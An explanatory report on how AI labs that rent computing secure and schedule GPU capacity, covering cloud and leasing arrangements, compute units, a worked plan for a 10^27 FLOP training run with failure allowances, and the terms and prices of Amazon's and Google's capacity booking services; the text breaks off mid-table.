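# How AI labs that rent their computing secure and schedule GPU capacity, and what this means for the growth of training compute

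## What AI labs rent, from whom, and how capacity is measured

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, through repeated arithmetic on a large body of data. This arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The most advanced models need many of these chips. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 GPUs, and Elon Musk's company xAI assembled more than 100,000 to train Grok 3, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

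### Why a run needs a cluster

A training cluster is a group of accelerators with a network fast enough for all of them to work on one model at once. A run that takes two months on 1,000 chips would take more than 160 years on one chip, so the lab splits the work. Usually, many copies of the model each process a different slice of the data and compute changes to the parameters. The chips then exchange and average these changes, and begin the next step from the same updated parameters. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the lab also splits each copy across several chips, which pass partial results to one another within every step.

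Chips exchange data throughout a training run, and a slow link or a missing chip can hold up all the others. A lab therefore cannot easily form a 1,000-chip cluster from 500 chips in one state and 500 in another, or from 500 that are free today and 500 that come free in March.

Builders therefore arrange the network in layers, with the fastest links over the shortest distances. Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* describes two such designs. Amazon joins 64 Trainium2 chips into a unit with shared memory, then uses a second network to connect the units within and between buildings. Google joins TPUs into blocks of 64, then uses optical switches to combine the blocks into pods of up to 9,216 chips.

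After taking over xAI, SpaceX rented Colossus 1, the data centre xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee, to Anthropic in its entirety. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports delays on the network links to the owner's other sites and mismatches between kinds of chip. With these problems, the site's more than 200,000 GPUs were worth more to SpaceX rented out as a separate cluster than as an extension of its other clusters.

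### Owning, renting and leasing

A lab can get access to a cluster in three ways. The first is to belong to a company that owns one. Google and Meta buy accelerators for their own data centres. Before SpaceX took it over, xAI was the only major independent lab that owned most of the computing power it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

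The second way is to rent a cloud service. The provider owns or secures the chips, runs the building, power supply and network, and gives the customer access for a period. OpenAI and Anthropic have obtained most of their capacity this way. OpenAI had a single provider in early 2023. By August 2026, its partners included Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* by its finance chief (Friar, 2026). Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Smaller labs also rent this way. Cloud companies often rent a customer hundreds or a few thousand GPUs for weeks or months, which is enough for a serious training run without having to build anything.

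Under the third arrangement, leasing, the lab signs for a building and its power with one company and for the chips with another, and pays a specialist to run the site. Anthropic calls its version Anthropic Direct. Unlike in a cloud contract, Anthropic secures the building early and settles on the chips later, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, which cites the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. The chips can belong to a separate financing vehicle. One such vehicle bought Google-designed chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

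Real sites seldom fit a single category. Crusoe, a developer, built OpenAI's main site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle leases and operates it, and OpenAI uses the computing, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus*. In Ohio, OpenAI has taken a ten-year lease on a data centre that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own, with Nvidia guaranteeing part of the financing, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). OpenAI has also invested $500 million in SB Energy, so it owns part of the company it is leasing from. In Georgia, OpenAI is designing and developing its own campus, according to its announcement *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026).

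Some companies that own computing capacity also rent it from others or rent it out. Meta owns capacity and rents more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside renters as well as corporate users of Google's own models, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026). SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). For planning, who legally owns the chips matters less than who can decide what they do next month and who pays if they stand idle.

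### Why labs rent, and what it costs them

Renting reduces the capital a lab needs up front. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, a tiny fraction of the value of the leases it had signed for future capacity. Its landlords and suppliers can raise the rest because lenders accept the lab's promise to pay as security. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) presents this as a deliberate OpenAI policy of "keeping the balance sheet light, partnering rather than owning". OpenAI probably did not choose this policy entirely freely. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* summarises reporting by The Information that OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres and could not get financing on competitive terms.

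Labs also rent because it can be faster than building, if the provider already has a data centre running. SpaceX expected to hand over Colossus 1 within about 30 days, whereas a new data centre of that size typically takes more than a year to build. But renting isn't faster when the cloud company has no free capacity. xAI tried to work with Oracle on the cluster for Grok 3, then bought the chips itself because that was faster.

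Renting also gives labs access to chips that are hard to get any other way. Five companies hold most of the world's stock, so a lab that needs a large number soon has few other places to go. Some chips are available mainly through the cloud of the company that designed them. Anthropic, for instance, uses Trainium chips in Amazon's data centres and has rented TPUs from Google.

Renting makes a lab dependent on its suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they might put their own computing needs first and might learn about its business from its orders, as *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) recounts. A prospectus lists possible risks, so the warning isn't evidence that a supplier has done either. A supplier that relies on a lab's payments also has a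 strong motive to keep it as a customer. But motives can change, and either party can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

Labs that rent capacity also take on fixed bills. Anthropic has purchase and lease obligations of about $901 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that Anthropic owes much of this money however little capacity it uses, while many of its customers can cut their spending with little or no notice. Shorter commitments reduce that exposure, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic pays significantly more for them.

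### The units

Four units recur in contracts, forecasts and news reports, and they measure different things.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, such as a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Manufacturers quote a peak speed, which depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Nvidia's H100, which has become the standard GPU for comparisons, peaks at 1,979 teraFLOP per second (a teraFLOP is 10¹² FLOP) with 8-bit numbers and at about half that with 16-bit numbers.

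Rented GPU capacity is usually priced by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU rented for one hour. An hourly price also lets outsiders estimate the number of GPUs a lab rents from its spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending at the end of 2024 at an annual rate of about $3.58 billion and assumes a price of $1.95 per H100-hour. At that price, renting one H100 for all 8,760 hours in a year costs about $17,000, so the spending corresponds to roughly 209,000 H100s.

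Large deals usually state capacity as the electric power a site can supply, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). The figure can mean either IT power, which covers only the servers and network equipment, or facility power, which adds cooling and electrical losses. The Ohio site, for example, will need 10 gigawatts to run 8 gigawatts of IT equipment. Computing capacity also depends on which chips the site uses, which a power figure doesn't specify. On Epoch AI's figures, an H100 accounts for about 1,450 watts of IT power, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A megawatt of Nvidia's newer GB200s provides as much peak speed as about 1,200 H100s.

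The H100-equivalent, or H100e, deals with the second problem. A group of chips' H100e total is the number of chips times the ratio of each chip's peak 8-bit speed to the H100's. A Trainium2 chip counts as about 0.66 H100e, and one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs as about 2.3, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains. Measured growth depends on the unit. OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity in H100e grew faster, about 17-fold, because the newer chips do more computation per watt.

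Epoch AI has estimated the compute stock that five labs had at the end of 2025, meaning all the accelerators each lab could use for any purpose, including answering customers' requests.

| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
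| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The ranges are wide because labs rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI has to infer them from power, spending and known sites. Renting can also change the ranking quickly. The May 2026 agreement for Colossus 1 moved about 300,000 H100-equivalents of capacity to Anthropic, equivalent to half of xAI's total.

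### From chips to training compute

Training compute, the total FLOP spent on training one model, follows from four numbers:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data, memory and one another, and some fail.

Epoch AI uses the example of 1,000 H100s rented for two months. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation over 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, the chips perform 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 5.2 million, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is the same order of magnitude as the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. The run uses 1.44 million GPU-hours and draws about 1.5 megawatts of IT power. Renting the chips would cost about $2.8 million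 at the 2024 price above.

The peak speed has to match the kind of arithmetic the run uses. Using the 8-bit figure in this example while keeping utilisation at 30% wrongly doubles the answer. The utilisation figure needs as much scrutiny, because a contract fixes the number of chips and the dates but not how well the lab's software will use them. Colossus 1 reportedly reached only about 11% when its owner was using it. At that rate, the 1,000 chips would need about 164 days instead of 60 to do the same work.

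### Lead time and run length

The seconds in the formula are counted from the start of the training run, so they exclude the procurement lead time, which is the time from an order or signature to the first usable accelerators. This lead time ranges from days for a small cloud reservation to years when someone must first build a data centre. Anthropic procures computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Forecasters sometimes use "lead time" more broadly. Epoch AI, for example, measures it from planning a new model to releasing it, which includes the training run.

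Using more chips shortens the training run but not the wait for the chips to arrive. Suppose a lab signs for a cluster that arrives 15 months later and then trains for three months. Twice as many chips, at the same utilisation, would halve the run and finish the model six weeks sooner. Halving the wait for the chips would finish it seven and a half months sooner. For the lab that rents 1,000 H100s within a few days, almost all of the waiting is for the run itself.

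## Turning a training plan into chips, dates and a budget

A lab that wants to rent chips for a training run has to tell providers how many it needs and for which dates. It calculates the number of chips from the training compute, the type of chip, the utilisation and the length of the run. It then adds an allowance for failures and works out the price and the latest date on which it can sign. For example, a lab might plan a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on Nvidia's B200, a recent data-centre GPU. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to use more than a tenth of that compute was Grok 3, in February 2025.

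### Fixing the target and choosing the chip

The compute target depends on the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Two of the six run the model forward and four work out how to adjust it, according to a formula from the research group EleutherAI. A model with one trillion parameters and 167 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 10²⁷ FLOP. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the planner counts only the parameters in use.

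The planner also has to decide which stages the target covers. Labs usually pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that pretraining one model took 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, and its main reinforcement learning campaign took about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks. The second stage therefore used roughly 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as the first. About 80% of its GPUs were producing attempts rather than updating the model, so the six-operations formula would have missed most of the GPU-hours. In this example, the 10²⁷ FLOP covers pretraining only.

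A lab choosing between chips should compare the useful computation each gives per dollar. The B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. If the lab reaches the same utilisation on both, the B200 is cheaper per unit of computation when it rents for less than 2.3 times the H100's price.

The B200's peak speed in ordinary training is 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. This is the dense speed, meaning that the chip does every multiplication. NVIDIA (2025) lists twice that, 4.5 × 10¹⁵, but notes in a footnote that this is the speed "with sparsity", when the chip can skip numbers that are zero. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives the dense figure directly. CodeSOTA's *B200* (2026) labels the higher figure as dense, so a lab that used that figure to plan would book half the chips it needs.

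### Estimating utilisation

At 40% utilisation, a B200 performs 0.9 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁷ operations therefore takes 1.11 × 10¹² GPU-seconds, or about 309 million GPU-hours.

Whether 40% is realistic depends a great deal on the model. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs with a 175-billion-parameter model. Reflection AI reached only 21% in pretraining when everything ran smoothly. Its average was 18%, because the cluster took time to return to full speed after each restart. In later stages with longer documents, utilisation fell to 13.7% and then 7.7%. Part of the gap with ByteDance probably comes from the design of Reflection AI's model, Beam. It is a mixture of 256 experts, so the chips spend time passing tokens to the chips that hold the right experts. At 20% utilisation,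 the example run would need 617 million GPU-hours instead of 309 million.

Beam's figures also allow a check on the method. Its 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reflection AI counts 77% of the 21.9 days as productive. In that productive time, 6,144 GPUs at 18% utilisation would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 10% of the first figure. This agreement supports the method at least for a run 300 times smaller than the example.

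Utilisation is best estimated from a measurement with the same kind of model, on the same chip and at a similar scale. Small tests tend to overstate it. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a Korean cluster of 504 B200s, describes a team whose training speed fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second when the team went from 16 machines to 60. The team had to change how it split the model to recover the speed.

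### More chips or more days

The lab needs about 129,000 chips to complete its 309 million GPU-hours in 100 days, before any allowance for failures. Halving the length of the run would double the number of chips. The power column uses SemiAnalysis's figure of roughly 1.7 kilowatts per B200, which includes the surrounding equipment.

| Length of run | B200s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 257,000 | 437 megawatts |
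| 100 days | 129,000 | 219 megawatts |
| 200 days | 64,000 | 109 megawatts |

All three runs use the same number of GPU-hours, so each costs $0.93 billion at $3 per GPU-hour or $1.85 billion at $6. They differ in how hard the cluster is to find and run, and in how old the model's methods are when training ends.

For the 50-day run, the lab has to find a quarter of a million chips that can work together. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs has to span several buildings, and that a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Meta keeps each copy of the model inside one building or part of one, so that only the updates exchanged between copies cross the longer links. The more chips a run uses, the more of its time it is likely to spend on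 communication, so the 50-day run may not reach the same 40%.

The 200-day run fits on a much smaller site, but it has to start 100 days earlier to finish on the same date, so it has to use older training methods. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, with a range of two to six. At the central estimate, starting 100 days later has the same effect as about 35% more compute. The smaller cluster makes up for that only if it is considerably easier to get or to keep running.

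### Why a run is unlikely to last much more than a year

Labs have increased training compute partly by making runs longer. Epoch AI attributes the growth since 2018 mainly to three factors. Each year, the number of chips in a run rose 1.69-fold, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for about a third of the growth. Utilisation added little, rising by perhaps 10% a year in the few models with data.

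Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also attributes a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs, based on growth of 4.8-fold a year since 2020. The share is less certain than it seems when the two sources agree. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that frontier runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which would account for closer to a fifth of that growth.

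The case that this lengthening has to stop comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose a lab has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants the most computation by a deadline. If it waits, the same money buys better chips, but they have less time to run. Call the yearly rate of improvement *g*, and the time between the start and the deadline *L*. The total computation is the quality of the chips at the start multiplied by *L*. Waiting one more day improves the chips by a fraction *g*/365 and shortens the run by a fraction 1/(365 × *L*). Waiting pays until those two are equal, which gives:

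**best run length = 1 ÷ yearly rate of improvement**

If only hardware improves, at a rate of 0.28 a year, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years. When Sevilla and colleagues add improvements in training methods, at 0.54 a year, it drops to 1.2 years. Rising budgets give labs another reason to wait before starting a run, and including them shortens the best length to 6.5 months. A lab that can add new chips during a run has less reason to wait for a larger budget, and a calculation added in 2026 gives 10.2 months for that case.

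Epoch AI more recently estimated that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold. Together, these give a continuous growth rate of about 1.4 a year, which makes the best length for a training run 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep getting longer at the recent pace, they will reach that length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

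This limit is gradual. By the same formula, after adjusting for better methods, a 12-month run achieves only about 6% less than the best run would, an 18-month run about 30% less, and a two-year run more than 50% less. A lab with a good reason could therefore train for a year and lose little, but it would have to expect unusually slow progress to plan a two-year run.

The formula treats the whole price of the chips as a cost of one run, so a short run wastes money. But a lab that rents by the hour stops paying when its run ends, and Sevilla and colleagues expect such labs to wait as long as they can, then train briefly on many more chips, provided the run takes only a small part of the capacity on offer. A lab renting 1,000 chips can count on meeting that condition, but one that needs 129,000 can't. If the larger lab has to rent whole sites for years, its position is much closer to an owner's.

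Run length also matters to people outside the lab. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* notes that a longer run gives researchers more time to inspect a model during training, and that short runs may make some kinds of regulation harder.

### Allowing for failures

The 309 million GPU-hours cover only useful work, so the reservation also has to include hours lost to interruptions. One broken GPU can stop the entire run. The lab then has to find the fault, replace the machine, reload the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state), and repeat any work done since.

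*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the best-known record of interruptions to a large training run, from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Tom's Hardware reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, according to Data Center Dynamics.

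Some later runs have done better. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 97% productive time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Meta's more recent runs on about 32,000 GPUs achieved 95–97%, according to Salpekar and colleagues. Both companies have large teams and years of practice at this, so a lab on its first big cluster should not plan on matching their figures.

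Reflection AI's 77% is more sobering, and the company published enough detail to show where the time went. About five of the 21.9 days were unproductive. For 1.7 of those five days, the company used the cluster for other purposes. The run also needed 103 recoveries, with a median of 9.7 minutes before training resumed. If every recovery had taken the median time, they would have taken only about 17 hours in total. The remaining two and a half days or so must have gone on slower recoveries and repeating lost work. Multiplying the number of failures by a typical restart time will therefore underestimate the time lost.

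After training resumed, the cluster took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. Reflection AI counts this warm-up against utilisation, not productive time, so a planner who uses its 77% figure for productive time should pair it with the 18% average utilisation rather than the 21%. Productive time rose to 92.3% over the last 3.4 days, after the company relaunched the run with a batch of fixes.

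Training runs can lose time even when nothing breaks. In ByteDance's records, 17% of incidents were deliberate restarts to change code or data. Machines can also slow down without failing. In a study that Lablup cites, 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had at least one such slowdown, and those jobs took 35% longer on average.

Larger clusters lose more time because failures come more often and each restart takes longer. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster has a failure every 18 minutes and that restarting the whole cluster takes about 10 minutes. That leaves 8 productive minutes in every 18, or 44%. They divide the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so when a chip fails, only its group restarts and the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to three minutes and raised productive time to 80%.

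The 44% depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. Llama 3's rate, scaled in proportion to the number of chips, would mean a failure about every 30 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which matches another estimate that Lablup cites. With 10-minute restarts, productive time would be 67%. But at Meta's higher rate, the 50-day run on 257,000 chips would have a failure about every seven minutes. A 10-minute restart would not finish before the next failure, so the run would hardly progress. A lab can choose the short run only if its software can keep training through failures.

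For the example, 80% is a reasonable assumption, since Meta's test was at nearly the same scale. The 129,000 chips then need 125 days instead of 100. If the lab had reserved them for 100 days, the run would have ended at only 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The lab also needs spare machines so it can replace a broken one without waiting for the provider. ByteDance keeps four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. The Korean cluster had three spares for 60 machines. Reflection AI used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, running lower-priority work on the other eight until it needed them. Allowing 3% for spares brings the example to about 132,000 chips and 397 million GPU-hours.

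### Price and the latest date to sign

The reservation costs $1.19 billion at $3 per GPU-hour and $2.38 billion at $6. The lowest price CodeSOTA listed for a B200 in April 2026 was about $6. The $3 price assumes a discount for a large, long order, and the actual price would depend on the length of the commitment and market conditions. Neither total includes reinforcement learning or the experiments before the final run.

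The lab finds the latest signing date by counting back from the release. Suppose it wants to release the model on 1 December 2028 and allows 60 days for reinforcement learning and testing. Pretraining has to finish by 2 October, so it has to start by 30 May. Checking the cluster and rehearsing the run take another 30 days, so all the chips have to be working by 30 April 2028. This deadline applies to the last delivery the run needs, because the first few thousand chips are of little use to a run planned for 129,000.

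The lab has to sign by 30 April 2027 if the chips take 12 months to arrive, or by 30 October 2026 if they take 18 months. This six-month uncertainty is longer than the training run.

The rehearsal can reveal faults that appear only at full scale. On the Korean cluster, tests on two to four machines found nothing wrong, but a storage bottleneck appeared at about 60. But if the provider charges from delivery, 30 days on the full cluster cost about $286 million at the lower price, though that money isn't wasted if the lab can use the time for experiments. Reflection AI first ran its final software and settings on part of its cluster, and compared the speed and memory use with its estimates before committing the rest.

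### What moves the budget most

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which uses both of Reflection AI's figures. The last column shows how long the run would take if the lab had already fixed the number of chips.

| Assumption | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | Days on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: 40% utilisation, 80% productive time | 397 million | $1.19 billion | 125 |
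| 50% utilisation | 318 million | $0.95 billion | 100 |
| 20% utilisation | 795 million | $2.38 billion | 250 |
| 95% productive time | 335 million | $1.00 billion | 105 |
| 44% productive time | 723 million | $2.17 billion | 227 |
| Reflection AI's 18% and 77% | 917 million | $2.75 billion | 289 |

Utilisation deserves the most attention. Halving it adds as much to the bill as doubling the hourly price, and also makes the run four months longer. A lab can negotiate the price before it signs, but may learn its real utilisation only once the cluster is running. On a very large cluster, low productive time can raise the bill and lengthen the run almost as much as low utilisation. On a cluster of 10,000 to 30,000 chips, the published figures for productive time mostly fall between 77% and 97%, so a wrong guess has a much smaller effect.

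Someone judging another lab's plan can check its assumed utilisation and productive time together by dividing the training compute by the total GPU-seconds in the reservation, then by the chip's dense peak speed. The result is 31% for the example and, before counting the spare GPUs, about 14% for Beam's pretraining. A plan that comes to 50% would need ByteDance's 55% utilisation and 90% productive time, and its planners should be able to point to a run of their own that came close. A result above 60% most likely means that someone used the wrong peak speed.

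The dates can also contain warning signs. A reservation exactly as long as the calculated run leaves no room for failures. A failure allowance based on a 10,000-chip run will be too small for 100,000 chips, and a schedule that starts the run on the day of the first delivery leaves no time for testing or for the remaining chips to arrive. If the run in the example is late, each extra week on the full cluster costs about $67 million at the lower price, and the lab can get that time only if the provider hasn't already promised the chips to someone else.

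## Booking GPUs for a fixed block of time

The quickest way to secure chips for known dates is to book a capacity block through a cloud company's website. A block reserves a fixed number of accelerators for fixed dates, and the lab can book one without a long contract and usually without speaking to a salesperson. Amazon and Google sell blocks this way, and a few smaller markets also let customers resell time they don't need. Blocks are far too small for a run on 129,000 chips, but they are large enough for a good deal of serious training.

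### Amazon's Capacity Blocks

Amazon rents its GPUs in machines called instances, most of which hold eight. To find a block, a customer enters the type and number of instances, the length of time, the earliest start and the latest end. Amazon shows the cheapest offer that fits, with its start time, location and total price. A block can last 1 to 14 days, or a multiple of seven days up to 182, according to Amazon's guide *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*.

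A block can start as soon as 30 minutes or as late as eight weeks after it is booked, and can hold up to 64 instances, or 512 GPUs. Under AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, an organisation can hold up to 256 instances on any date across all its accounts, so it needs four separate blocks to reach the maximum of 2,048 GPUs. The newest chips may not be available through self-service booking. When Amazon launched its GB300 systems in December 2025, AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025) told customers to contact a sales representative.

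The customer pays the full price in advance. Amazon bills the account within 12 hours of the purchase and releases the block if the payment fails, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*. A full block of 512 H100s for 182 days cost about $11.6 million at the US rate that took effect in July 2026. After paying, the customer can't cancel, move or split the block. It can share most kinds of block with other accounts in its organisation, which helps if one team finishes early and another has work waiting.

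When the block starts, the customer launches its machines by giving the reservation's ID. The block ends at 11:30 UTC on its last day, but Amazon starts shutting the machines down at 11:00. On its UltraServers, which closely link up to 72 GPUs, the shutdown starts an hour before the end.

A customer that needs more time can ask for an extension as early as 56 days and as late as one hour before the block ends. AWS's *Extend Capacity Blocks* allows any number of extensions, up to 182 days in total. The customer again pays in advance, and Amazon grants the extension only if it has free capacity.

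### Google's calendar and flex-start modes

Google's closest equivalent is calendar mode. The customer looks up which dates have chips free and submits a request, and Google accepts or rejects it within a minute. The table compares the two services, with Google's terms taken from Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*.

| | Amazon Capacity Blocks | Google calendar mode, GPUs | Google calendar mode, TPUs |
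|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | 30 minutes after booking | 87 hours after booking | 6 hours after booking |
| How far ahead | 8 weeks | 60 days | 120 days |
| Length | 1–14 days, or whole weeks up to 182 days | 1–90 days | 1–90 days |
| Largest single booking | 64 instances | 80 machines | 1,024 chips |
| Payment | In full at booking | From the start date | From the start date |
| Cancellation | No | No | No |

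Google charges later, which helps a lab that is short of cash, but the booking is just as binding. The customer can't change a request after submitting it, so a lab that needs another week for a run must submit a new request for that week. Google promises to place GPUs close together, but for TPUs it promises only to try.

Flex-start mode is for work that can wait. The customer asks for a number of chips and a length of time, and the request stays open until capacity becomes available. The machines then run for at most seven days. *Dynamic Workload Scheduler* (Lohmeyer and Ionita, 2023), Google's announcement of both modes, says that customers pay only for the time they use and that short requests usually start sooner than long ones. The mode suits experiments and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A lab could do a three-week run in three pieces, but it wouldn't know when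 each piece would start.

### Markets that let customers resell

Amazon and Google don't refund a block that the customer turns out not to need. SF Compute, which runs a market in GPU time, lets its customers sell time to each other. A buyer names a number of eight-GPU machines, a period and the highest price it will pay. If the market has that time at that price, the order goes through at once. Otherwise, the buyer can leave the order open, and can choose to accept part of what it asked for, as SF Compute's *Orders* explains.

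A customer can resell any part of the time it owns. If it has a machine for 12 hours and finishes in eight, it can offer the last four. It can also offer hours in the middle and restart its work afterwards. SF Compute takes a fee from each sale and pays the customer the rest in credits, but it doesn't guarantee a buyer.

SF Compute reports that its customers recover an average of 25% of what they spend by reselling GPU time. Resale is better understood as insurance against booking too much than as a discount, which is what the company calls it. A customer that pays $4.50 per GPU-hour and resells a quarter of its hours at that price recovers 25%, but it has still paid $4.50 for every hour it used. The company's example of a price that falls from $4.50 to about $3.38 spreads the net cost over all the hours purchased, including those the customer sold. The insurance is weakest when demand falls,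 because many customers will then be trying to sell at once.

SF Compute also sells "callable" time, which another customer can take over by paying a price the first buyer sets in advance, up to 1.5 times the first buyer's own maximum price. The first buyer makes a profit if this happens, but its machines stop with at most a minute's warning and it loses everything on their disks. A training run can use callable time only if it saves its progress often and can restart automatically.

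Other companies are trying similar ideas. Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) advertised an auction of H100 machines by the week, from August 2026 to January 2027, with a standing offer to buy back unused time. That would let a lab fix a price for January in July, much further ahead than Amazon or Google allows. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* reports that in GPU rental markets generally, some buyers end up with machines whose storage or network doesn't suit their work, and some lose their chips to a higher bidder. A lab planning to train across many machines should therefore check how they are connected before it compares prices.

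### How Amazon sets its prices

Amazon publishes an hourly rate for each instance type in each region and reviews the rates about every three months. Customers pay the rate in force when they book, even if the rate changes before the block starts, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*.

In January 2026 Amazon raised many of these rates by about 15%. An instance with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, went from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. Amazon had cut block prices three times in the previous two years. It told ITPro that the increase reflected the supply and demand it expected that quarter.

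Corey Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs, disagreed. In a post quoted by InfoQ (2026), Quinn pointed out that Amazon had changed its published rates by the same amount everywhere, and called this "a policy decision, not supply/demand". The two accounts can be reconciled, because Amazon sets the price of its blocks instead of auctioning them, and a forecast of demand can inform that decision. The H200 rate also rose by 15% in Northern California, where it was already higher, which fits a company-wide decision better than a response to local shortages.

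Amazon raised prices a second time, by about 20%, on 1 July, according to Converge Digest. This brought the H200 instance to $47.76 an hour, 38% more than at the start of the year. The Miami Herald, citing Business Insider, reported that the July increase applied only to GPUs booked for a fixed block of time.

Because prices change in steps, the booking date can matter a great deal. Booking 512 H200s for 28 days cost about $1.71 million on 30 June and about $2.05 million a day later, even if both blocks started in August. A lab should therefore find out when the next price review is due and consider booking before it, but only if it is sure it will be ready on the dates it books, since it can't cancel.

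### The largest run that fits

Amazon's limits on size and length put a ceiling on how much training a customer can do with booked blocks. At 40% utilisation, 2,048 H100s running for 182 days, or 15.7 million seconds, perform:

**2,048 × 0.989 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15.7 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

This would cost about $46 million at the July rate. The calculation assumes that the run loses no time to failures and that the four blocks are close enough together to work as one cluster. If the run loses 10% of its time, the total compute falls to about 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

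The table compares this ceiling with other bookings and with some well-known models. All the bookings assume 40% utilisation.

| Booking or model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 512 H100s for 182 days (one Amazon block) | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
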